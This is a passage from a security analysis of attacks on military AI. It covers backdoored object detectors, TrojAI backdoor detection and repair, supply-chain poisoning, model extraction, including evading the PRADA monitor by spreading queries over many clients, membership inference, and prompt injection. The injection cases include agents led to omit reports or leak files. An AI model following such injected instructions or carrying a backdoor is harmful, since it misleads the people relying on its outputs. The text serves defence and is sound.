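Researchers have studied backdoors in military object detectors much less, partly because few suitable images are public. Liezenga and colleagues therefore built their own data set, MilCivVeh, from 1,456 online pictures with 2,438 labelled objects of three kinds: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They blended a small colourful patch into some of the training images, changed the labels in those images to "military truck", and trained two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors. If the backdoor worked, a detector would label any vehicle as a military truck when the patch was in the picture.

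For each poisoning level, the table gives the highest attack success rate across nine patch sizes and the same detector's F1 score on clean images. F1 combines missed objects and false detections into one number, where 100 is best.

| Detector | Images poisoned | Highest attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5 |
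| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

These are poor results for the attacker, who has to corrupt 40 percent of the training images to succeed half the time. At that level, the detector performs so badly on ordinary images that its owner would surely notice. The detectors also often mistook vehicles for military trucks in clean images, at a rate similar to or above the attack success rate. Much of the reported success may therefore come from the many wrong labels and have little to do with the patch. If so, the attack is closer to general degradation than to a working backdoor. Liezenga and colleagues also doubt that the attack is practical, but they warn that stealthier methods already exist for simple image classifiers and might also work on detectors.

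I would be careful with the percentages, however.

MilCivVeh is so small that 30 percent of it is at most 437 pictures, not far from the 250 documents in the other experiment. The two experiments are too different to compare properly, but a percentage measured on a tiny data set is a poor guide to how much an attacker would need to poison in a large one.

The second half of the study presents AutoDetect, a method for finding poisoned images before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The researchers trained it on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds roads and trucks fairly well but artificial patches badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every window of 25 by 25 pixels and flags the image if the largest error would be unusual among clean images. On MilCivVeh it reached an AUC of 0.941. AUC, the area under the curve that plots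 detections against false alarms, is the chance that a random poisoned image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best existing method the researchers tried scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh and did much worse on two civilian data sets, where AutoDetect scored 0.965 and 0.970.

AutoDetect does little better than guessing on small patches. On the larger civilian set, it scored 0.503 for patches 10 pixels wide and 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such small patches can poison a model at all, yet the 39.4% in the table came from a 10-pixel patch. They also added their patches digitally and used mostly pictures taken from the ground, whereas a drone would look down.

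Half of the images in the detection test contained a patch, which is far more than a defender should expect. Suppose a program catches 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a set of 100,000 images with 250 poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned images and almost 5,000 clean ones. A reviewer would then have to check about 5,200 images instead of 100,000, and about one in 23 of those would be poisoned.

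### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

A buyer often receives a model without its training data, so they cannot scan the data for poisoning. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find out whether software could tell a backdoored model (a "trojan" in the programme's terms) from a clean one without that data. NIST built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, and tested the contractors' detection software on models the contractors had never seen.

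Reese and colleagues report two main methods for detecting backdoors. The first, weight analysis, checks a model's parameters for statistical anomalies, usually with a classifier trained on models known to be clean or backdoored. It is fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. It works best on small models when the tester has similar models for comparison, and less well on large models, where a backdoor's traces are hard to find among the many other parameters.

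Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a suspected target label t, the tester searches for a pattern p that turns many different clean inputs into t, with a penalty λ that keeps the pattern small:

$$\min_p \left[\sum_i L(f_\theta(x_i+p),t)+\lambda\|p\|\right]$$

A defender can test a model for a backdoor by calculating how small a change would make it classify every picture as a lorry. A clean model should need a large change, whereas a backdoored one may need only a small patch. An evasion attacker makes nearly the same calculation, but here the defender runs it on their own model. It takes a lot of computing, but it was arguably the programme's most successful method. The best team reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 in the first four rounds on image classifiers and 0.96 in a round on object detectors. The method did worst on models that detect malicious network traffic, where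 the AUC was 0.71. Results also depended on the team, as another team scored only 0.61 on one of the same sets of image classifiers.

Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 at detecting backdoors in language models, but the test set had only 12 models, and each backdoor linked a fixed phrase to a fixed response. Evaluators later tried the four best detectors on 12 other models, whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, and in the worst case the result fell to about chance. Such backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible texts to search and because a trigger can be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation.

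False alarms were a problem throughout. Detection programs sometimes flagged clean models for "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns by accident and an opponent can exploit much like a planted trigger. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Both kinds of weakness need fixing, so the difference may not matter much to a commander, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to accuse a supplier of sabotage.

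Even a correct alarm leaves the owner with a model he can't use. TrojAI's later rounds therefore tested repair, with a score called fidelity:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts it from 95% to 19% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. On image classifiers, simple pruning of suspicious weights reached 0.52, while a method that corrects the network's internal signals as it runs reached 0.97. That method had the advantage of training on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored. On language models, the best result on the programme's leaderboard was 0.52, but this overstates how well the repair worked, because the first factor counted the clean models in the test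 as fully repaired. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty, and that security needs defences at every stage of the supply chain: checks on data sources, records of where data and models came from, tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

### Ways into the supply chain

Open data sets are the most accessible route for poisoning. Military developers increasingly use them, Liezenga and colleagues write, because building a detector without public data or pretrained models takes too long or is impossible. Large public data sets are often spread across many servers, and some of those servers' domain names eventually expire. Security researchers have shown that an attacker can buy such a domain and replace the files, which developers then download without knowing they have changed.

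Attackers can also download a popular pretrained model, train a backdoor into it and upload it under an almost identical name. Researchers demonstrated the look-alike name with a tampered model called PoisonGPT. Retraining a model for a new task may not remove a backdoor, as an early experiment on traffic signs showed. Attackers may also alter a genuine model where it is stored. The security company Wiz found flaws in the model-hosting platform Hugging Face that gave its researchers access to other customers' private models.

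Contractors and employees already have access that an outsider would have to steal. Reese and colleagues cite press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Little about the case is public, and most of the other insider cases they cite are thefts of code or trade secrets.

These mostly demonstrate access. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and scans of models in public repositories found no coordinated campaign. They do know of cruder attacks, in which criminals uploaded models containing ordinary malicious code and spammers tried to weaken Gmail's filter by gradually shifting what it learns to treat as spam. The absence of known backdoors is only weakly reassuring, because the scans relied on the same detection methods that struggle with large models and unusual triggers.

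The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is the clearest suspected case of a political campaign aimed at training data. ExecutiveGov reports that a study from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described it as a coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda, and that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab then found that popular chatbots cite domains linked to it. Such campaigns matter to the Pentagon because GenAI.mil runs on commercial models trained partly on public web text.

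But a chatbot that cites a website may have found it through a web search while answering, rather than in its training data. The citations show that the network's material reaches users, but not that it has changed the parameters of any model, let alone one in military use.

The 250-document result is also a poor guide to what such a campaign could achieve, because a rare trigger has almost no competing text, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine competes with many accurate reports. The closest evidence is the experiment in which attackers shifted a model's beliefs by poisoning 0.1 percent of its initial training data. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million tokens of propaganda. This is far more than 250 documents, but not obviously beyond a well-funded state that can generate text automatically. The propaganda would also have to get through the developers'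 data filters.

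## Copying a model or recovering its training data (extraction and inference)

Extraction and inference attacks get information out of a model, usually by sending it queries and recording the answers, whereas poisoning puts the attacker's material into one. An attacker uses extraction to obtain the model itself or something that behaves like it, and inference to learn facts about its training data, which for an intelligence agency may be more sensitive than the model.

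### Copying a model through its answers

To copy a model f, the attacker sends it many inputs x_i and trains his own model g, with parameters φ, to give the same outputs:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i L(g_\phi(x_i), f_\theta(x_i))$$

The attacker trains the copy in the ordinary way, but uses the target model's outputs as the correct answers, so he doesn't have to label any examples himself.

A linear model is simple enough to copy exactly. Its score is

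$$f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b$$

which has n + 1 unknowns, the n weights and the constant b. An input of all zeros returns b. An input with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere returns w₁ + b, so subtracting b gives w₁, and the same trick works for every other weight. With two weights, suppose that the inputs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) return 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. Then b is 0.5, w₁ is 0.3 and w₂ is −0.4, and the attacker can work out the score for any input. Other sets of n + 1 queries do just as well, as long as none of the answers follows from the rest. The 10,000-pixel tank detector from the section on evasion would take 10,001 queries, or less than three hours at one per second.

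This only works if the system returns full-precision scores. If it rounds confidence to a whole percentage, the attacker can't see the effect of a single white pixel with a weight of 0.01, which moves the confidence from 50% to 50.25%. He then has to alter many pixels at once and send more queries. If the system returns only the label, he can find where the label changes but not the size of the weights, because doubling all the weights and the constant leaves every label the same.

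Large networks are harder to copy because many consist of a vast number of linear pieces, each valid for a small region of inputs, and n + 1 queries inside one region recover only that piece. The attacker can't query every region, so he trains a copy to match the target on the inputs he tried and hopes it matches elsewhere. If he copies a vehicle detector using pictures of European roads, the copy may behave quite differently from the original in a desert.

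But the attacker may need only an approximate copy. In the linear evasion example, a substitute with the right sign for 80% of the weights still gave the attacker 60% of the full effect. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Model Extraction Attacks* that a copy also lets an opponent develop and test evasion offline, where the defender can't see it. A crew could try a hundred paint schemes on the copy before painting a truck. The other reason to copy a model is to get its capabilities without paying to develop them.

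### Many clients, one attacker

Schwarzer and colleagues, from the defence company Thales and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, argue that extraction is becoming a threat to classified military networks, not only to companies that sell access to their models. Classified networks are closed to outsiders, but NATO forces plan networks in which many platforms share the same AI services, so an intruder who controls some of the connected machines can send queries from inside.

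Defenders usually try to detect model copying by looking for odd patterns in each client's requests. Schwarzer and colleagues tested one such defence, PRADA, which raises an alarm if the spacing between a client's successive requests looks unnatural. PRADA needs a minimum number of requests from a client, 50 in this experiment, before it can assess the spacing. An attacker can stay below that minimum by spreading requests over enough clients.

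The researchers simulated an attack of 2,500 queries, first from one client and then from 400. They also tried a modified defence that pools requests from all clients.

| Test | Hostile requests flagged | Share of flagged requests that were hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One client, watched separately | 46.2% | 100% |
| 400 clients, each watched separately | 0% | – |
| 400 clients, requests pooled | 83.1% | 100% |
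| 400 clients, requests pooled, attack mixed with ordinary traffic | 99.3% | 1.0% |

The first row is better for the defender than it looks, because one correct alarm is enough to cut off a client. In the second row, the defence never ran its test because each client sent only six or seven requests. Pooling requests across clients solved that problem until the attacker adapted. In the last test, only 1% of the alarms were correct. Since 99% of the traffic was harmless, flagging every request would have been just as accurate, so the alarms no longer helped identify the attacker.

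Hiding 2,500 hostile queries at that ratio takes about 250,000 requests in total, or 625 per client. A simple limit on volume might catch this, but the study didn't test one. The target was a small network that reads handwritten digits, not a military system. The weakness of per-client thresholds hardly depends on the target, though, because it follows from the arithmetic. The results cover only detection, so they don't show how good the stolen copy was. Schwarzer and colleagues extend their conclusion to other defences, including some that add noise to the answers, but they tested only PRADA. They recommend monitoring the whole system and estimating how much information the queries extract together, which is sensible but so far untested.

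### The laboratories' claims of large-scale copying

The largest alleged cases of extraction outside the laboratory involve commercial language models. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes extraction when someone covertly does it to another company's model.

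In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI and Google made similar disclosures that month, according to Just Security. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Google described attempts against its Gemini models.

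By September Anthropic's list had grown to seven laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the company's figures of over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in fourteen days of July. All the campaigns targeted generally available models rather than the more restricted Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

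Two of these campaigns would look very different when monitoring individual accounts. On its busiest day, Alibaba's alleged operation sent almost three million requests from just over 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day. Those requests would have looked like ordinary use because they came from customers of Moonshot's own Kimi model, who were unaware that Claude was answering them.

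Outsiders can't easily check how much of this is true. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* reports that China's government rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The newest allegation, that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, comes from anonymous sources quoted by The Information. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support it, and that similar outputs alone don't prove that one model learned from another. However, OpenAI says it disrupted a related campaign involving more than 15,000 users and links a core group of them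 to Moonshot.

People also dispute whether the practice is wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, places the February accusations in a long argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Tom's Hardware adds that American companies arguably trained their own models on pirated books and scraped articles, and cites a claim that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. This weakens the moral complaint but has little bearing on security, because an opponent who copies a model gains the same thing whether or not the owner deserves sympathy.

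It is uncertain how much the attacker gains. The number of exchanges measures effort, and none of the published figures shows how much the accused companies' models improved. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed copied capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, and that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The second claim is plausible, because training a copy on the original's useful answers would not necessarily teach it the original's refusals. But both claims are predictions, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

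Copies could also help an enemy prepare transfer attacks on the US military. The Pentagon runs commercial models on classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so an enemy who can't reach a model there may be able to pay to query a closely related one. A copy of Claude is becoming less useful for this because, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September. Copies of OpenAI's models would be more relevant, although the accusations don't address how well attacks carry over from a distilled copy.

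Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new safeguards have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. Sources cited by IBTimes UK say that the restrictions pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. Some developers also buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, so the model's owner has no suspicious query to detect.

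### Finding out what was in the training data

A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular record was in the training set. It works because training lowers the loss on exactly those records. The simplest version guesses "member" whenever the loss on the record is below a threshold:

$$L(f_\theta(x),y)<\tau$$

The usual measure of success is membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If the test flags 700 of 1,000 records that were in the training set and 400 of 1,000 that were not, its advantage is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1.

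A test with a low advantage can still be useful to an attacker. Suppose an attacker has a list of 10,000 names, 50 of which are in the training data. The test above flags 35 of the 50 and 3,980 of the others, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged names is correct. Another test flags only 10% of the members but just 0.01% of the rest. Its advantage is about 0.10, but on the same list it flags five members and one outsider. Someone hunting for informers would much prefer the second test. An agency measuring how much its model leaks should therefore look at the true positive rate when false positives are very rare, as well as the test's average performance.

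Learning that a person's data is in a training set reveals little for most civilian data sets, but if the set consists of surveillance targets, it reveals that the person is a target. A man who suspects that he is being watched could use access to the agency's face-recognition model to test whether his photograph was in the training set. The test would be less reliable if he used a different photograph from the one in the set, as he probably would.

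Secret sources are in a worse position because a foreign counter-intelligence service may hold the exact record they passed on. Suppose an informer gave an agency an internal memo and the agency trained a model on it. If the foreign service can query the model and finds that it predicts the memo's wording unusually well, the service learns that the memo leaked, and it already knows who had access to it.

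Kiribuchi and colleagues list six ways to gather information about training data. Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already, but the other five recover information the attacker lacks. Attribute inference fills in a missing field of a partly known record. Property inference recovers a fact about the whole dataset, such as that most of the images show desert, which may suggest where an army expects to fight. Model inversion and data reconstruction try to recover the inputs themselves, such as a recognisable face. Data extraction gets a generative model to output text it memorised.

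Memorisation is a by-product of ordinary training. A language model can predict the end of a common phrase from general patterns, but it can lower its loss on the grid reference of a particular safe house only by storing that string in its parameters. Rare details are therefore especially exposed when a model memorises them, and an intelligence archive consists largely of such details. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, reduces this leakage but makes the model somewhat less accurate.

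### Training on classified data

These leaks matter more if the Pentagon goes ahead with a plan, made public in 2026, to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified material. The department is discussing the plan, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Language models already read such material, for example to analyse targets in Iran, but they do not learn from it. Training would take place in accredited data centres on a copy of the model. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance.

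Those precautions mainly stop secrets from reaching the company. They do less to prevent leaks between the model's users, who hold different clearances and, even at the same level, may have no need to know each other's sources. Once a model has learned from a surveillance report, the content is spread across its parameters, so access to it can't be restricted as it could be for a file. An analyst cleared for logistics could ask an ordinary question and receive a detail from a human source's report without knowing where it came from. A hostile insider could search for such details deliberately. The safe rule would be to give the model the classification of its most secret training document, but that would shut out many of its intended users. Separate models for each group of users would avoid this, but they would cost more and each would have less data to learn from.

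The alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A search program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input for one answer. Fortune (2026) describes systems for the US government that keep sensitive documents in walled-off libraries, separate from what the model learned in training. The library can check each user's permissions before releasing anything, and analysts can be limited to documents that fit their job, as the head of one supplier explains in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*. The model doesn't retain the document afterwards, provided that nobody keeps the exchange for later training. But it can use only what the search finds and what fits into its input, so it won't learn patterns that run through thousands of reports. This is presumably why the Pentagon wants training as well.

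The plan does not appear to have gone far. The official quoted in the original report said the department would first test how well models perform after training on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The steps reported since then concern using models rather than training them. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies to deploy their systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). On 31 August it added a military version of ChatGPT to its approved tools, but only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Vincent calls the new models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", which might suggest training has started, but that platform is also unclassified.

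## Hidden instructions to language models (prompt injection)

Retrieval adds documents to a model's input, alongside the user's request. An opponent who writes one of those documents can put instructions to the model in it. This requires no access to the model, its training data or the network it runs on.

### Why a model can't separate orders from reading matter

An assistant's input usually has a part s with the developer's standing instructions, a part u with the user's request and a part d with the documents to read. The software joins them into one string, and the model works out the probability of each next token t from all of it:

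$$p_\theta(t \mid s, u, d)$$

Nothing in this calculation prevents the model from following instructions in d. Developers label the parts and train the model to give more weight to s and u, but labels and training only change the probabilities of its outputs, and the text in d changes them too.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no such separation between instructions and other text. David C therefore calls them "inherently confusable" and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

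Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would also make it less useful. A user who asks for help with the steps in a repair manual wants the assistant to follow the manual. If an honest report mentions that an annex corrects its figures, a good assistant should open the annex.

### Injection, poisoning and plain falsehood

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. An earlier post by the NCSC describes a user who creates an input to make the model behave in unintended ways, such as revealing confidential information. In a defence ministry, that would take an insider or a stolen account. In indirect injection, the attacker can't use the system, so he plants the instruction in something it will later read. David C's example is a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction for the recruiter's model to approve him. Armed forces have more reason to worry about indirect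 injection, because an enemy can publish documents far more easily than get an account.

ExecutiveGov discusses indirect injection under the heading of data poisoning, but the two need different defences. A poisoned model can mislead every user until somebody repairs or replaces it. Injection does not change the model's parameters and works only while the injected text is in the input, so deleting the document ends the attack unless the assistant has copied the instruction into its saved notes. Screening the training data does not stop injection. The same web page can be used for both poisoning and injection, which is one reason to watch state-run websites written for models.

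A forged report that only misinforms the model is ordinary disinformation, which other sources can expose. A hidden instruction telling the model to leave a genuine report out of its summary is harder to catch, because the omission gives the reader no claim to check.

### One hostile document in a morning's reading

Suppose an intelligence cell uses an AI assistant to summarise 200 intercepted and open-source documents every morning, and one of them contains an instruction from the opponent.

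If the assistant can only write a summary, the worst result is a bad summary, which might omit a report of a river crossing or describe a reliable source as doubtful. This could still be serious, because the cell uses the assistant to avoid reading all 200 documents. The closest measurements come from *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tested instructions hidden in documents that a model turns into compliance paperwork. The instructions succeeded 10.7% of the time on average against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and over 83% against three small open models. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted some types of instruction much better than others, and attempts to suppress content, probably the closest to omitting a report, worked against it 5% of the time.

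A summary can do more damage if other software acts on it. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Pentagon ordered a trial of AI tools for classifying and declassifying documents in October 2026. If a language model reads the documents in that trial, a sentence in a document could influence that document's classification level, even though the model can only write a label.

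If the assistant can also search files, the instruction can make it open files that the user is allowed to read but didn't ask for, and copy their contents into a summary that goes to more people. The combined information may be more sensitive than any single file. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom describes a hypothetical AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to assess which units will soon be unready. In his example an authorised user requests the assessment, but an injected instruction could also make the system produce it.

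Once the assistant can send messages, the opponent may get it to send him the material or to send a false request in the user's name. A closed network would stop the message from reaching him directly, though an accomplice inside could still collect it. The user may not notice the attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, tested a civilian version in which a marketing email made an assistant mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary.

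### Language models in the US military

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, started with Google's Gemini and had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). By July 2026 it had reached 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The latest figure, reported in September, is more than 2 million users in one week, in a department of just over three million people (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

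The platform handles sensitive but unclassified material, and officials don't intend its models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). But some of the work is close to military planning. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Nine writers finished it in six weeks, while a much larger staff normally takes six to nine months.

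The platform takes in outside text by design. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that Gemini checks its answers there against stored Google search results, which some service members feared could corrupt the data. The search results are meant to reduce factual errors, but they may also let anyone who can publish a web page get text to the model.

ExecutiveGov counts eight companies in the May 2026 agreements to put AI on classified networks, one more than first reported. Language models are also moving into targeting and planning software. MeriTalk describes a Pentagon task force that builds agents for units on several platforms, including GenAI.mil and the Maven Smart System. Access to Maven is widening. The Vanguard USA's *GAO* cites an October DefenseScoop report that the Marine Corps had told units at every level to give authorised staff their own accounts.

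Army Cyber Command is giving agents roles in both defending and attacking networks, with a human checking all their work for now, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. An agent that defends a network is hard to protect from prompt injection because it has to read log entries and files that an intruder may have written.

### How often injection succeeds

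None of these accounts gives an injection success rate for a military system, so the evidence has to come from tests of commercial and open models. The results vary greatly, largely because only some tests let the attacker learn from failed attempts.

The developer Reflection AI tested 11 open models with a fixed attack in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It planted the same message, written as if it came from the user, in the material the models had to read, with one attempt per test run.

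Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition and designed its scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Participants could see each response and adjust their text. An attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AI agents to adapt the attacks. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, they gave 16 cooperating agents up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The table shows their results with the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, which was also the most resistant target.

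| Test | Attacker | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report*, two test sets | Fixed message | One per test run | GLM-5.3: 0–0.1%; Kimi K3: 0–0.2%; Beam: 3.1–3.6%; Inkling 1T: 43.4–45.4% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | People, adaptive | Many, rate per attempt | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.5%; Gemini 2.5 Pro: 8.5% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | AI agents, adaptive | Up to 150 per scenario | Gemini 4 Argon: 13%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 66%; Kimi K3: 95%; GLM-5.3: 99% |
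| Kurakin and colleagues | AI agents, adaptive | Up to 320 per scenario | Gemini 4 Argon: 34%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 90%; Kimi K3: 99%; GLM-5.3: 99% |

GLM-5.3 looks almost immune in the first row and almost defenceless in the last two, but the tests aren't directly comparable. Reflection AI's attacker tried to trigger plainly harmful actions, such as forwarding a security code, whereas Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model has less reason to refuse. They also switched off the separate protections that surround Gemini in Google's products. Even so, a near-zero score against one fixed message is weak evidence of safety against an attacker who tries again.

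Resistance also depends on the attacker's skill. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all or nearly all scenarios for 150 attempts. A score from this year may therefore overstate how well a model will resist attackers who use next year's models.

A low success rate per attempt also adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1% and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

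$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} = 1-0.366 \approx 63\%$$

At the 0.5% that Dziemian and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 4.5, the same sum gives 39%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The 1% might be an average over a few situations in which the attack nearly always works and many in which it never does, where repeating it would not help. However, an attacker who learns from earlier attempts should do better than the formula predicts. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants kept finding attacks that worked.

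For Gemini 4 Argon, a 13% success rate within 150 attempts corresponds to about 0.09% per attempt. If that rate had stayed constant, the success rate within 320 attempts would have been roughly 26%, but it was 34%. A higher figure is what one would expect if the agents were learning, though with only 100 scenarios some of the difference may be chance.

An enemy can plant 100 documents with little effort but usually won't see what the assistant does with them, whereas the attackers in both adaptive tests did. Dziemian and colleagues also showed participants the conversation so far and told them exactly which action to aim for. They regard their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often they happen. An enemy could get some of this feedback by rehearsing on the public version of a model that the military uses, but it is uncertain whether the attack would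 then work on the military's version. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, but Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks saved from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

### Making the model harder to mislead

Developers can train a model on examples of injection until it mostly ignores the injected instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made Gemini considerably more resistant without much effect on its normal work, but that no model is completely immune. In newer results, the strongest attacker still succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts against Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 97% against Gemini 3.6 Flash, although better training against injection may not be the only difference between the two models.

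An easier measure is to tell the model in its standing instructions that documents are data and that only the user gives orders. In Reflection AI's main test, this cut the attack's success rate from 43.4% to 1.1% against Inkling 1T and from 32.5% to 5.2% against GPT-OSS-120B, and both models lost little or no ordinary usefulness. But the test used the same fixed attack message as before. Kurakin and colleagues describe an experiment by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who adapted to the defences raised the success rate against twelve of them from nearly 0% to over 90%.

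Filters check text for injected instructions before the model reads it. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. He also recommends logging what the model does, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed ones may reveal the attack. Logging helps less if the attacker has already practised on a commercial copy of the model.

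All these measures lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, but an opponent can make up for this with more attempts. If better training cuts the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the opponent needs 1,000 independent attempts instead of 100 for a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That is a real obstacle if each document must be smuggled in by hand, but hardly one if the opponent can publish them automatically.

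### Limiting what a misled model can do

Restricted permissions work differently. Let p be the chance that an injection succeeds, A the set of actions the assistant can take and h(a) the harm that action a would do. For a single attempt that triggers one action,

$$\text{expected harm} \le p \times \max_{a \in A} h(a)$$

Training and filters reduce p, while permissions remove the worst actions from A. If the morning summariser has no means of sending messages, it can't send one even when p is 1. An ordinary program enforces the limit without interpreting the document, so no wording in the document can change the limit. Human approval of an agent's actions is another possible check, but it depends on what the person notices.

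David C passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Under this rule, an assistant reading intercepted enemy messages would have almost no privileges. It could not compare an intercept with the agency's own files, which is one of the more valuable things an analyst might want it to do.

Separating the untrusted text from the tools recovers some of that usefulness. One model, which has no tools, reads the intercept and fills in a fixed form with, say, a place, a date and the name of a unit. Another model, which isn't given the intercept, selects the files to search based on the analyst's request, and an ordinary program inserts the values from the form into the search. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar design. An injected instruction can still put a false place name on the form and so send the search to the wrong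 files, but it can't add a new step such as emailing the results. The drawback is that the assistant can't change its plan when the intercept contains something unexpected.

Somebody also has to set these limits for each system. GenAI.mil has more than 100,000 custom agents, many of them probably simple, and it would be easy to leave one with access to files or messages its task doesn't need.

Restricting permissions helps least with the assistant that can only write text, because omitting the river crossing from a summary involves no forbidden action. The cell could have the model summarise each document separately, so that an instruction in one can't affect how the model treats the other 199. The step that combines the summaries would still need care, because the instruction might survive in its own document's summary. The model would also lose the chance to spot connections between documents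 while reading them.

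## Reliability against an opponent and how it is tested

Tight permissions limit the damage a misled system can do, but a commander also needs to know how often the system will be wrong when an opponent is trying to mislead it. Ordinary trials don't measure this, however carefully testers run them.

### Average case and worst case

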